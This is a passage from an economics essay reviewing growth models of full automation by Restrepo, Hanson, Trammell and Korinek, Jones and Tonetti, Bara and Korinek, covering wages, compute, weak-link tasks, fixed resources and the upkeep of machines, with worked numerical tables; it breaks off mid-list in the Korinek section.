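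Investors cannot respond in this way in Restrepo's model, where the supply of compute is fixed at each moment. People earn the value of the compute their work saves, and scientific progress makes that compute more productive. Restrepo's equations imply that wages and output per unit of labour both rise as fast as general technology. If compute doubles every two years and q is one-third, they rise about 12% a year. Total output grows 46% a year, so people's wages still shrink towards zero as a share of income.

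Firms also choose which technologies to improve. Trammell and Korinek explain that inventions which make human labour more productive have usually been the most profitable, because labour was the scarce input. Once machines can replace workers, labour no longer limits output, so improving the machines becomes more profitable than making workers more productive.

Such improvements can lower wages even with constant returns to scale, because they draw capital away from the tools people use. In an example by Trammell and Korinek, one sector produces goods with robots alone, and another produces the same goods with people and equipment. If robots become twice as productive and equipment has an exponent of one-third, equipment per worker falls by 65% and wages fall by 29%. For wages to rise, technology in the human sector must improve more than half as fast as robots do. Automated research could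 achieve that, but firms would have less and less reason to fund research on tools for people, because the human workforce would hardly grow while the number of robots that could use a better design grew rapidly.

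## Fixed resources, ordinary capital and returns to scale

In Hanson's model, output per intelligence falls because machine workers multiply faster than the things they work with. Land and minerals are fixed. Factories and other ordinary capital can grow, but they don't get cheaper as fast as computers do. If production needs no fixed resources, growth accelerates, but output per intelligence usually still falls. It stops falling if workers need no ordinary capital either, as in the economy Restrepo describes.

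### Output from compute and labour alone

Restrepo's account of automated science builds on a simpler model of production. The economy does many kinds of work, and either people or computers can do each kind. If c is the amount of compute that replaces one person in a particular kind of work, then

work done = people + compute / c

The model assumes that c is finite for every kind of work and that total compute grows without limit. Because some work is physical, "compute" can also mean a bundle of computing power and energy. Restrepo argues that enough compute can even make up for the lack of a human touch. For example, few people would insist on a human therapist if an AI system as good as the world's best therapists knew them perfectly and was available at any hour.

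Returns to scale are constant, so doubling every kind of work doubles output. Nothing else goes into production.

Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that output can grow without limit only if the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, does too. Producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning that output can grow without limit while the amount of that work stays fixed and its value stays bounded. Crafts, literature and hospitality may be supplementary.

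Restrepo proves that machines eventually do some of the work in every bottleneck. The argument has three steps:

- If the economy simply spread its compute evenly over all kinds of work, output would grow at least in proportion to compute. An efficient economy does at least as well, so output grows without limit.
- By definition, the amount or the value of each kind of bottleneck work must then also grow without limit. If the amount does, machines must be doing the work, because the number of people is fixed.
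- If the value does, it eventually exceeds what the same compute could produce elsewhere, so firms move compute into that work.

If people alone did some bottleneck work, its amount would stay fixed while everything else grew, so machines would do some of it too. This is compatible with Ricardo's theory of trade, even though the theory suggests that people and machines should each specialise in what they do relatively well. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country likewise produces both goods.

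Once machines work in every bottleneck, a person whose work would take c units of compute is worth exactly c units of compute. People and computers can then share one unit of measurement, and constant returns make output proportional to the total:

**Y = v × (total compute + compute that people's work replaces)**

Here v is the extra output from one more unit of compute. After full automation, the contributions of people and machines add, whereas before they might have multiplied, as in a Cobb-Douglas function. Supplementary work that only people do adds another bounded amount. Therefore, in the long run, output grows as fast as compute. If compute doubles every two years, output grows 35% a year without any other technological progress.

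### What people earn

People earn v × c, the value of the compute they save, so they choose the work that is hardest for machines. In an invented example, a hundred people do easy work and hard work, and output is the square root of the product of the two amounts. Replacing a person takes one unit of compute in easy work and four in hard work.

| Compute | Output | Pay per person | People's share of output |
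|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 1,100 | 1 | 9% |
| 40,000 | 10,100 | 1 | 1% |

Without machines, half the people do each kind of work. With plenty of compute, they all do hard work and their pay doubles to 1. Pay then stays at that level, and the owners of compute receive all further growth.

Restrepo argues that average pay ends up at least as high as it was before machines. If a small, representative group of people moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would produce as much per person as before, given constant returns and no other scarce inputs. Output in the rest of the economy would fall by what they now earn. Competitive markets already make total output as large as possible, so the move cannot raise it, and the group's current pay must be at least equal to the old pay. People with particular skills may still earn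 less than before, because the argument only covers the average.

It compares wages with those in an economy with no compute at all, so it doesn't rule out a fall from today's wages. Suppose that compute in the example reaches 40,000 while machines can still do only the easy work. People then earn 10 each, because hard work is scarce. When machines become able to do the hard work too, output jumps from 2,000 to 10,100, but pay drops from 10 to 1, which is still twice the level without machines.

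Restrepo finds that sudden falls like this can happen when firms have plenty of compute but are waiting for better algorithms. If they have the algorithms but are waiting for compute, total wages rise smoothly. In *Discussion*, a comment on the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) therefore doubt that workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation. They also point out that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

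The limit on pay also applies to supplementary work that machines leave to people, because firms would automate that work if it paid more than the cost of the compute that could do it instead.

People's share of income would shrink towards zero, though perhaps not soon. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and that of a human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18. If replacing a worker takes as much compute as a brain, replacing four billion workers would take between 4 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^27 operations a second. Compute would have to double 12 to 22 more times before it accounted for half of all income.

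### The objection to constant returns

Output per unit of labour doesn't fall in this model because no other input becomes scarce as machines multiply. Thompson and colleagues object that scarce materials such as rare earths could still limit growth. For Restrepo's results to hold, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

Returns may also diminish in consumption. The model's production function turns work directly into well-being, so doubling all work makes people twice as well off. In practice, people want a different mix of goods as they get richer, and they can have enough of some things.

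Thompson and colleagues also make the growth result easier to reach by not requiring machines to do every task. They doubt, for example, that any amount of compute could replace athletes, because spectators pay partly to see them struggle. Growth can still continue without limit if machines can do a set of tasks that is enough, on its own, to keep output growing.

Restrepo accepts that the argument about pay fails if production needs other finite resources, because people in the zone without AI would have to compete for them. The size of the problem depends on the share of output those resources earn. If land earns a fixed 5% of output in the example with easy and hard work, each new machine lowers pay slightly, but output would have to grow more than 500,000-fold before people earned less than they did without machines. If land earned 23%, the share that Hanson's main example leaves unexplained,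 tenfold growth would be enough to lower pay that far.

Restrepo replies that even then, the combined income from wages and land would be higher than before. This helps people who own land, but not those who live on wages alone. The other reply is that AI would help expand the supply of usable land and energy.

### Growth when land is fixed

Growth can also be very fast when land earns a small share of income. Trammell and Korinek combine land with capital and labour in a Cobb-Douglas function and hold the human population constant. Before full automation, the feedback from output to investment works only through capital, which earns 33% of income. Output therefore grows at gA / 0.67, or 1.5 times the growth rate of general technology (gA). After full automation, capital can replace all labour, so the feedback works through everything except land, which earns 5% of income. Output then grows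 at gA / 0.05, or 20 times gA.

Long-run growth thus rises about thirteenfold even if machines never get cheaper. In Hanson's main example, growth rises only from 2.9% to 4.3% under the same assumption. The next table shows how strongly the result depends on the share of income that goes to fixed resources, assuming general technology improves 1% a year.

| Share of fixed resources | Long-run growth after full automation | Doubling time |
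|---|---|---|
| 23% | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 10% | 10% | 7 years |
| 5% | 20% | 3.5 years |
| 3% | 33% | 2 years |

The economy could take a long time to reach these rates, however. Suppose that land earns 5% of income, machines already do nearly all the work, people save a quarter of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. If capital is worth three years of output at the start, output grows 4% a year at first, 8% after 50 years and 11% after a century. If machines are so productive for their cost that capital is worth only one year of output, growth is 20% from the start. Cheaper machines therefore bring fast growth sooner, even though they don't change the long-run growth rate in this model.

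Wages still stagnate in the long run if technology improves all inputs equally. If it improves only machines, and machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages fall as fast as the machines improve.

Wages can still rise if machines are slightly imperfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek's condition implies that wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below one divided by land's share. If that share is 5%, the limit is 20, and at an elasticity of 5, which would still make machines very close substitutes, wages grow about 16% as fast as output. If the share is 23%, wages rise only if the elasticity is below about 4.3. Wages therefore fall only if fixed resources play a large role or machines can replace people almost perfectly.

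### What natural resources earn

The best evidence on fixed resources' share of income comes from Eden and Kuruc (2024), *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*. They estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of world income, and earned about 3% in 2019. The share has shown no trend since 1970, although the world's population has doubled and capital has grown much faster than the use of natural resources.

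The estimate covers underground energy and minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. Eden and Kuruc leave out urban land because people can create more of it and because much of its value comes from nearby buildings and people. Including urban land would raise the share.

These figures suggest that Hanson's 23% greatly overestimates what fixed resources earn today. If the exponents in the main example are scaled up to sum to 0.95, and machine prices still halve every two years, Hanson's formula gives growth of 250% a year instead of 45%. Output would double every three to four months. Factories could hardly expand that fast, so the model's assumption that investors can build machines instantly is no longer a reasonable simplification.

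Today's share could also be a poor guide to the share in a much larger economy. A Cobb-Douglas function keeps the share constant by assumption, but if the elasticity of substitution between natural resources and other inputs is below one, the share rises as resources become relatively scarce. The next table starts from a share of 3% and shows the share after labour and capital together have grown a thousandfold relative to natural resources.

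| Elasticity of substitution | Share of natural resources |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 97% |

In Hanson's main example, labour grows a thousandfold in under nine years and ordinary capital does so in about 15. Eden and Kuruc limit their conclusions to populations near those of the past, and warn that shortages could matter at much larger sizes. According to Trammell and Korinek, studies often find an elasticity far below one over short periods and a higher one over longer ones. This suggests that the share has stayed low because people kept inventing ways to use resources more efficiently. Very rapid growth would leave less time for such inventions, unless machines also sped up research.

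Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit on resources is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. Rare-earth metals occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so they could be extracted with enough energy. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

A factor of 5,000 allows about 12 doublings. If energy use grew in line with output, it would match all that sunlight after 43 years of growth at 20% a year, or 19 years at Hanson's 45%. Resources therefore allow an enormous expansion, but perhaps only for a few decades at these rates.

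### Hanson's model with constant returns

Without fixed resources, the exponents of labour, ordinary capital and computers in Hanson's model sum to one. The denominator of the growth formula is then zero, so no constant growth rate is possible once investors build machine workers. Hanson excludes this case by assuming diminishing returns, but these results follow from the same equations.

With constant returns, the inputs together receive all of output, so better technology must raise the pay of at least one of them. In growth rates,

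gA = (α + γ) × (growth of labour's pay) + β × (growth of the interest rate)

Machine workers and ordinary computers earn the same, so α and γ appear together. As before, that pay must equal P × (r + d). Once the interest rate r is much higher than d, pay grows at the growth rate of r minus d. Substituting this into the equation, and using α + γ = 1 − β, gives

**growth of the interest rate = gA + (1 − β)d**

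**growth of output per intelligence = gA − βd**

Suppose labour's exponent rises from 0.25 to 0.48 to make up the missing 0.23, and everything else in Hanson's main example stays the same. Before machine workers appear, output grows 5% a year and the interest rate is 7%. The next table shows what happens after they appear.

| Years after the first machine workers | Interest rate | Output per intelligence |
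|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 1 |
| 5 | 29% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.09 |
| 15 | 250% | 0.04 |

With impatience at 2%, consumption grows at the interest rate minus two percentage points. Its growth rate passes Hanson's 45% after about seven years and keeps rising. Growth this fast is not a realistic forecast.

Without fixed resources, output per intelligence still falls. It falls quickly at first, because the interest rate is still low compared with d. In the long run it falls at 16% a year, halving about every four years instead of every two as it does with fixed resources.

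The rest comes from ordinary capital. One unit of output always buys the same amount of ordinary capital, such as factories, but the number of machine workers it buys doubles every two years. In the long run, firms respond by halving ordinary capital per worker every two years. With β at 0.5, each halving cuts output per worker by 29%, and better general technology restores only about 2% over the same two years.

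The formula matches Trammell and Korinek's condition for falling wages when land is not scarce. In this example, general technology would have to improve by more than 17% a year to prevent the fall. Output per intelligence falls faster when ordinary capital is more important. If all three of Hanson's exponents rise in proportion until they sum to one, β is 0.65 and output per intelligence falls by 21% a year in the long run.

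Cheaper factories would also slow the decline. If the price of ordinary capital halved every four years while machine prices halved every two, output per intelligence would fall at about 8% a year. If both prices fell equally fast, output per intelligence would rise at gA. Machine workers might well make factories, robots and power stations much cheaper to build, but Hanson's model excludes this by fixing the price of ordinary capital at one unit of output.

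Restrepo's economy corresponds to the case where β is zero. Without ordinary capital or other technological progress, output per unit of labour stays constant however many machines there are. The model can represent physical work only if robots, power supplies and everything else that computers need for it can expand as readily as computing power.

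## The weak-links case for slower growth

In Hanson's model and Restrepo's, machines can eventually do all the work that growth depends on. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect this to take a long time. Until then, they argue, the tasks that people still do will be the weak links that hold back output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

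### Tasks that cannot replace one another

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine tasks in a production function of this form:

Y = (a₁X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂X₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Each X is the amount of one task done, each a measures that task's importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, as in Hanson's model. If σ is one, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. Jones and Tonetti set σ below one, so doing more of one task cannot make up for a lack of another.

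The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5 and there are two equally important tasks. Output is then 1 / (0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂). Suppose computers do the first task, people do the second, and the amount of human work stays at 1.

| Work done by computers | Output if σ = 0.5 | Computers' share of income if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Computers' share of income if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
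| 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 1.41 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 3.16 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 10 | 50% |
| 1 million | 2.00 | almost none | 1,000 | 50% |

With the lower elasticity, no amount of computing can raise output above 2. The computers' share of income also shrinks, because firms don't buy enough extra computing to make up for its lower price. When the price of one task halves relative to the other, firms' relative use of it rises by a factor of 2^σ, where σ is the elasticity. If σ is 1, relative use doubles and relative spending doesn't change. If σ is 0.5, relative use rises by a factor of only 1.41, so relative spending falls by 29%.

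In Hanson's main model, ordinary computers' share of income stays at 2% however cheap they become. US data look more like the middle columns of the table. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of income in private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computers took over new tasks throughout this period, which should have raised their share. If σ were one or more, cheaper computing could not have lowered that share, so the fall is good evidence that σ is below one. But the data end before the largest investments in AI.

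### How easily capital replaces labour

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 0.3, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. A review of many studies by Gechert and colleagues supports an average of 0.3 for those estimates, while Young estimates 0.4–0.5, and Oberfield and Raval 0.5–0.7. These figures should be higher than the elasticity between tasks, because firms also respond to expensive labour by giving more tasks to machines.

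The estimates count against Hanson's assumption that the elasticity between labour and ordinary capital is one, but not against the assumption that a machine intelligence can replace a person perfectly, because no past machine could do everything a worker does. The estimates also come from fairly small changes in prices and wages, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when a task becomes almost free.

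The economist William Nordhaus looked in economic data for signs that growth was about to accelerate. Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), a forerunner of the weak-links model, cites a 2015 version of this work. The published version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), focuses on how easily information and computing can replace other inputs. If substitution is easy, capital's share of income should rise and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus concluded that an acceleration was not near.

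In the data that Jones and Tonetti use, capital's share of income in US private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. Nordhaus's reasoning implies such a rise before growth accelerates. But computers' share of income fell, so cheap computing did not directly cause the rise.

### Unlimited software

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if some tasks became unlimited and free. Suppose software accounts for a share s of all income. The other tasks then account for 1 − s of the sum inside the brackets of the production function. When σ is below one, unlimited software reduces its own term to zero, so the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old value. The exponent outside the brackets is negative, so a smaller sum means higher output:

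**output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))**

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. If σ is 0.5, the formula gives 1/0.98, so unlimited software would make the economy only 2% richer. Jones gave the same figure in a talk in May 2026. The next table shows how many times larger output would become for different elasticities and shares of the economy.

| Elasticity between tasks | Software (2%) | A third of the economy | Half of the economy |
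|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 38 | 512 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Cognitive work earns roughly a third of the economy's income if it makes up half of all labour income. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from Jones's published article. In that calculation, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%. The formula gives the same answer with an elasticity of 0.2.

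The gains are small only if the elasticity is well below one. The calculation also leaves out that a richer economy would invest more, and that better software would speed up research and let machines take over new tasks, both of which could raise output further. An AI system that writes software could also do many other jobs, so the software industry's present size is a poor measure of the system's value.

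### Measuring past automation

To include new tasks and research, Jones and Tonetti first measured how automation has affected US growth. There are no official statistics on what share of tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100–150 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

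In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine and a person can do it at the same cost, as in Hanson's border job. The switch itself therefore saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × gap

Productivity here means output for given amounts of labour and capital. The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. Baseline growth includes people's improvement and any progress unrelated to machines or people.

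In private business, labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew 2.3% a year. Automation raised this rate by concentrating workers on fewer tasks, which strengthens the weak links. The effect equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, or 1.7/0.7 = 2.4 points. Subtracting it leaves baseline growth of about −0.1%. Total productivity grew 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income, so the gap must be about 1.3/0.35, or 3.7 points a year. Jones and Tonetti get 3.6 using unrounded figures.

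The last column of the next table shows how much productivity growth each sector would have lost if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 (for private business and agriculture) or 1987 (for the others).

| Sector | Productivity growth | Remaining human tasks automated each year | Gap between machines and people | Growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
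| Agriculture | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

Without new automation, machines would have kept improving, but capital's share of income in private business would have fallen almost to zero by 2023. Better machines would then have added very little to growth. In this account, most growth since 1950 came from using machines for more tasks.

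The gaps are minimum estimates if, as Jones and Tonetti assume, newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average human task. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex sums, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and handling objects tend to be easy for people and hard for machines.

ChatGPT's estimates are a more serious weakness. If the true automation rate were half as high, the minimum gap in private business would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the weak link in their results and planned to improve it.

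### Slow explosions

The simulations add research to the model, funded by a fixed share of output. The resulting ideas improve machines much more than people, so firms automate more tasks, which raises output and funding for research. Jones and Tonetti run the model from 2020 with two sets of numbers. In one, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in private business, and in the other, as fast as they have in the computer industry.

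| | Past pattern continues | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% higher than with constant growth | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

The faster scenario starts at twice the usual growth rate, so its dates only make sense if counted from when such rapid progress has spread to the whole economy. As before, infinite income is not a realistic forecast.

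Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually drops to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. Perfectly automating 95% of tasks would multiply output by only 20^(0.3/0.7), or 3.6. In the middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If past patterns continue, these three paths look almost the same for 75 years, so we cannot tell from present-day data which one the economy is on.

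In the middle case, whether growth explodes depends approximately on this ratio:

(people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

The ratio's numerator measures how much automation and better workers add to output per person, and its denominator measures the growth that funds further research. If the ratio is above one, growth keeps accelerating. Based on past patterns, the ratio is (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or just under one, and growth eventually settles at 19% a year. For the computer industry, the ratio is about two.

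Private business is therefore so close to the threshold that a small change in σ could move it across. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the ratio would be 1.3 and growth would eventually explode. When Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in January 2026, growth exploded in their main simulation. A low elasticity delays the acceleration in both cases, but the evidence isn't enough to determine what happens in the long run.

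The other figures have changed between drafts too. From January to March, the gap in private business fell from 6.2 points to 3.6, and the income gain in 2060 relative to constant growth fell from 19% to 13%. In the May talk, Jones put the income gain at 15% and growth in the faster scenario at 13% by 2040. In every version, the acceleration starts slowly, at least when past patterns continue.

Other estimates for the next decade are also modest. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that puts it at 0.7 points. Both figures are far smaller than the increase of about 40 points in Hanson's main example.

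### When machines can do the remaining tasks

Weak links stop slowing growth once machines can do every task. Firms can then move machines from tasks where they are plentiful to tasks where they are scarce. With constant returns to scale, twice as many machines can do twice as much of everything, whatever the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's own model gives explosive growth in this case, so their disagreement with Hanson is mainly about how long full automation will take.

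Peter McCluskey argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) that weak links will hold back growth for much less time than Jones thinks. He expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones thinks people will probably keep doing some tasks for several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 machines will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires. After that, he expects other limits on growth, such as energy.

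He objects mainly that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of AI systems that can transfer what they learn from one task to another. He also cites METR's finding that AI can complete ever longer tasks. The first point is strong, because a 70-year average cannot show a recent change. METR's results are weaker support for his dates, because they mostly concern software and the hardest tasks to automate may be physical.

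Growth can also accelerate before full automation if machines take over new tasks quickly enough. Davidson and colleagues reach this conclusion for research, and Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario illustrates it for the whole economy. Farboodi and colleagues find a similar effect when automation depends on data. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, firms direct capital towards the tasks for which they have the least data, so machines improve at the tasks that were limiting output. Machines' share of income then rises even as they get cheaper, because they take over new tasks faster than the tasks they already do lose value.

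In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, a single stock of ideas improves every task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that firms have strong reasons to aim research at the tasks that limit output. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number would depend on investment in AI. This would bring the model closer to Hanson's, and would relieve the shortage of human labour if digital workers could do the scarce tasks. AI might also help people do such tasks better without replacing them, which the model rules out. Coey only sketches these changes, and acknowledges that suggesting them is much easier than modelling them.

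McCluskey attributes almost all of his disagreement with Jones to when robots will be able to do general work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that forecasts among a broader group of experts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. So even if robotics progresses faster, many of them might still doubt that growth will soar.

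### The cost of physical work

Physical work may remain too expensive to automate even if machines can do it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this possibility to Restrepo's model of the economy. In Bara's example, cognitive and physical work each have an exponent of 0.5 in a Cobb-Douglas function. Replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 computer operations, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21, ten million times as many. Computing capacity grows 22% a year.

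Machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years but the physical work only after 92. In between, people earn half of all income. Output grows about half as fast as computing capacity, because the amount of physical work is fixed.

The long delay depends on two doubtful numbers. Bara starts with a capacity of 10^22 operations a year, but elsewhere gives world capacity as 10^22 operations a second, about 30 million times as much. The example also includes only a billion hours of human work a year, the work of about 500,000 full-time workers. With the higher capacity and four billion workers, machines would need about 25,000 times today's capacity to do everyone's work at the physical rate. Reaching that would take about 50 years at Bara's growth rate, but less than nine if capacity kept doubling every seven months, as Emberson estimates it has done since 2022.

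Computing is only part of the cost, since physical work also needs robots, materials and energy. Bara's stronger result assumes that machines can never do some essential physical work, whatever the cost. In the Cobb-Douglas example, people then keep half of all income forever. If the elasticity between cognitive and physical work were below one, their share would rise towards 100% as cognitive work became cheaper. The argument shows how much could depend on a few physical tasks that machines can't do, but not that such tasks exist.

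### Income per machine intelligence

The results here are inferred from Jones and Tonetti's production function and Hanson's rule that a machine must earn P × (r + d). Jones and Tonetti don't calculate output per machine intelligence themselves.

If the interest rate is constant and machine prices halve every two years, income per machine also halves every two years, whatever the elasticity. Output per machine equals income per machine divided by machines' share of total income, so it falls more slowly than income per machine if that share shrinks and faster if it grows. In the next table, income per machine starts at 1 and σ is 0.3.

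| | A machine's pay | Machines' share of income | Output per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| After ten years, if machines take over no new tasks | 0.03 | 0.9% | 3.5 |
| After ten years, if new tasks keep their share constant | 0.03 | 10% | 0.31 |
| After ten years, if new tasks raise their share to 50% | 0.03 | 50% | 0.06 |

If machines take over no new tasks, output per machine falls at σ × d, or about 10% a year, compared with 35% in Hanson's model. Investors build far fewer machines, because the output of the tasks that machines can do soon becomes plentiful. If machines take over new tasks just fast enough to keep their share constant, output per machine falls as fast as in Hanson's model. Capital as a whole keeps a roughly constant share in Jones and Tonetti's middle case.

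Full automation changes the result again because it raises growth and interest rates. If production needs only work that machines can do, output per unit of machine labour stops falling, as in Restrepo's economy. Until then, weak links can slow the fall in output per machine, but they do not raise a machine's pay. The extra output goes mostly to people, whose work is still scarce.

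## Machines as consumers and the question of subsistence

In Hanson's basic model a machine costs something to build but nothing to run, so its pay can fall towards zero as hardware gets cheaper. Real machines need electricity, cooling, repairs and space. If this upkeep costs u units of output a year, investors build machine workers until

pay = P × (r + d) + u

Owners keep a machine switched on only while it earns at least its upkeep, u. Upkeep therefore sets a floor under the wages of machines and of people who do the same work. Hanson mentions that wages could fall below human subsistence if machines could subsist on less than people need.

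### The floor under pay

Suppose a machine worker must earn $100,000 a year at first, of which $5,000 is upkeep. Hardware prices halve every two years, and upkeep stays the same.

| Year | Hardware cost | Upkeep | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $95,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $23,750 | $5,000 | $28,750 |
| 8 | $5,940 | $5,000 | $10,940 |
| 12 | $1,480 | $5,000 | $6,480 |
| 20 | $90 | $5,000 | $5,090 |

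For the first eight years pay falls almost as fast as it would without upkeep. Then it levels off.

A constant floor on machine pay would also end the rapid growth. If ordinary computers need upkeep too, the pay of both kinds of machine stops falling once hardware is nearly free. Hanson's formula then gives 4.3% growth, the same as when machine prices never fall. Growth stays fast only if upkeep also gets cheaper. If the cost of upkeep halved every four years, for example, growth would settle at 25%.

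If wages fell to the upkeep of a machine that does the same work, people could live on them only if their own upkeep cost no more. Suppose land is the only scarce resource, crops turn 1% of sunlight into food, and solar panels turn 20% into electricity. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, and the land that grows this food could supply 2,000 watts of electricity instead. If the machine runs on less than 2,000 watts, the wage won't cover the rent on the land that feeds a person. Cheaper land wouldn't help, because it would lower the machine's upkeep, and so the wage, by the same proportion.

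### People and machines on the same land

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats people and machines alike, whereas economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as equipment. Each type supplies labour, absorbs resources, and grows or shrinks in number depending on how much each member absorbs. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek told the Darden School of Business, but the economic function is the same. Each type's subsistence level is the amount of resources per member that keeps its numbers constant.

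*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) presents a later version of the model, in which the human population grows at its normal rate if income per head is at or above subsistence. Below subsistence, income limits the population. For example, if normal growth is 1% and income is 10% below subsistence, the population shrinks by 9% in one period.

The same slides divide US spending in 2018 between people and machines. Consumption by people was 68% of output. Investment, which Korinek counts as absorption by machines, was 18%, and government spending, which Korinek treats as shared, was 17%. The three figures add up to more than 100% because the country imported more than it exported. The division is rough because investment includes houses, and because much of what firms spend on running computers is a business expense that counts as neither consumption nor investment.

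In Korinek's main example, land and labour produce a single good, and machines are perfect substitutes for people:

Y = T^(1−α) × (labour of people + labour of machines)^α

T is the amount of land, or of any other resource that nobody can make more of. The frontier of sustainable populations consists of the largest combinations of people and machines that the economy can support indefinitely. It runs from as many people as possible, with only the machines that help support them, to machines alone.

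This invented example of the frontier sets α to one half and assumes that each person or machine supplies one unit of labour. A person needs one unit of output a year, and without machines the economy supports 100 people. The table assumes that people own all the land.

| Upkeep of a machine | Wage | Most people the economy can support | Machines working for them | Consumption per person if the population stays at 100 |
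|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 133 | 267 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 278 | 2,222 | 2.6 |

A machine with an upkeep of 0.8 needs less than a person but still makes people worse off. Without machines, the marginal product of labour is 0.5, because half of output is a return on land, so the machine would consume more than it added to output. Machines help people once their upkeep falls below 0.5. In general, to help people, machines must supply more than 1/α times as much labour per unit of upkeep as people do, where α is labour's share of output.

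As machines get cheaper to run, wages fall but people's total income rises. When a machine's upkeep is 0.1, wages cover only a tenth of what people need, and the rest comes from land. Someone without land could not survive on wages alone.

The result therefore depends on who owns the land. For Korinek, the human end of the frontier could mean either that people own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are free but own nothing and spend all their pay on upkeep. In the row with an upkeep of 0.25, if machines owned half the land, the economy would support only about 93 people, fewer than before there were machines. At the other end of the frontier, 1,600 machines would produce everything for one another. Korinek uses this case to reject the common objection that an economy needs people to buy its products, since machines or their owners can buy them instead.

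Korinek then considers a more general economy with many goods, in which machines keep becoming more productive. Human pay and the human population both shrink towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

- Machines have no property rights, so the economy stays at the human end of the frontier.
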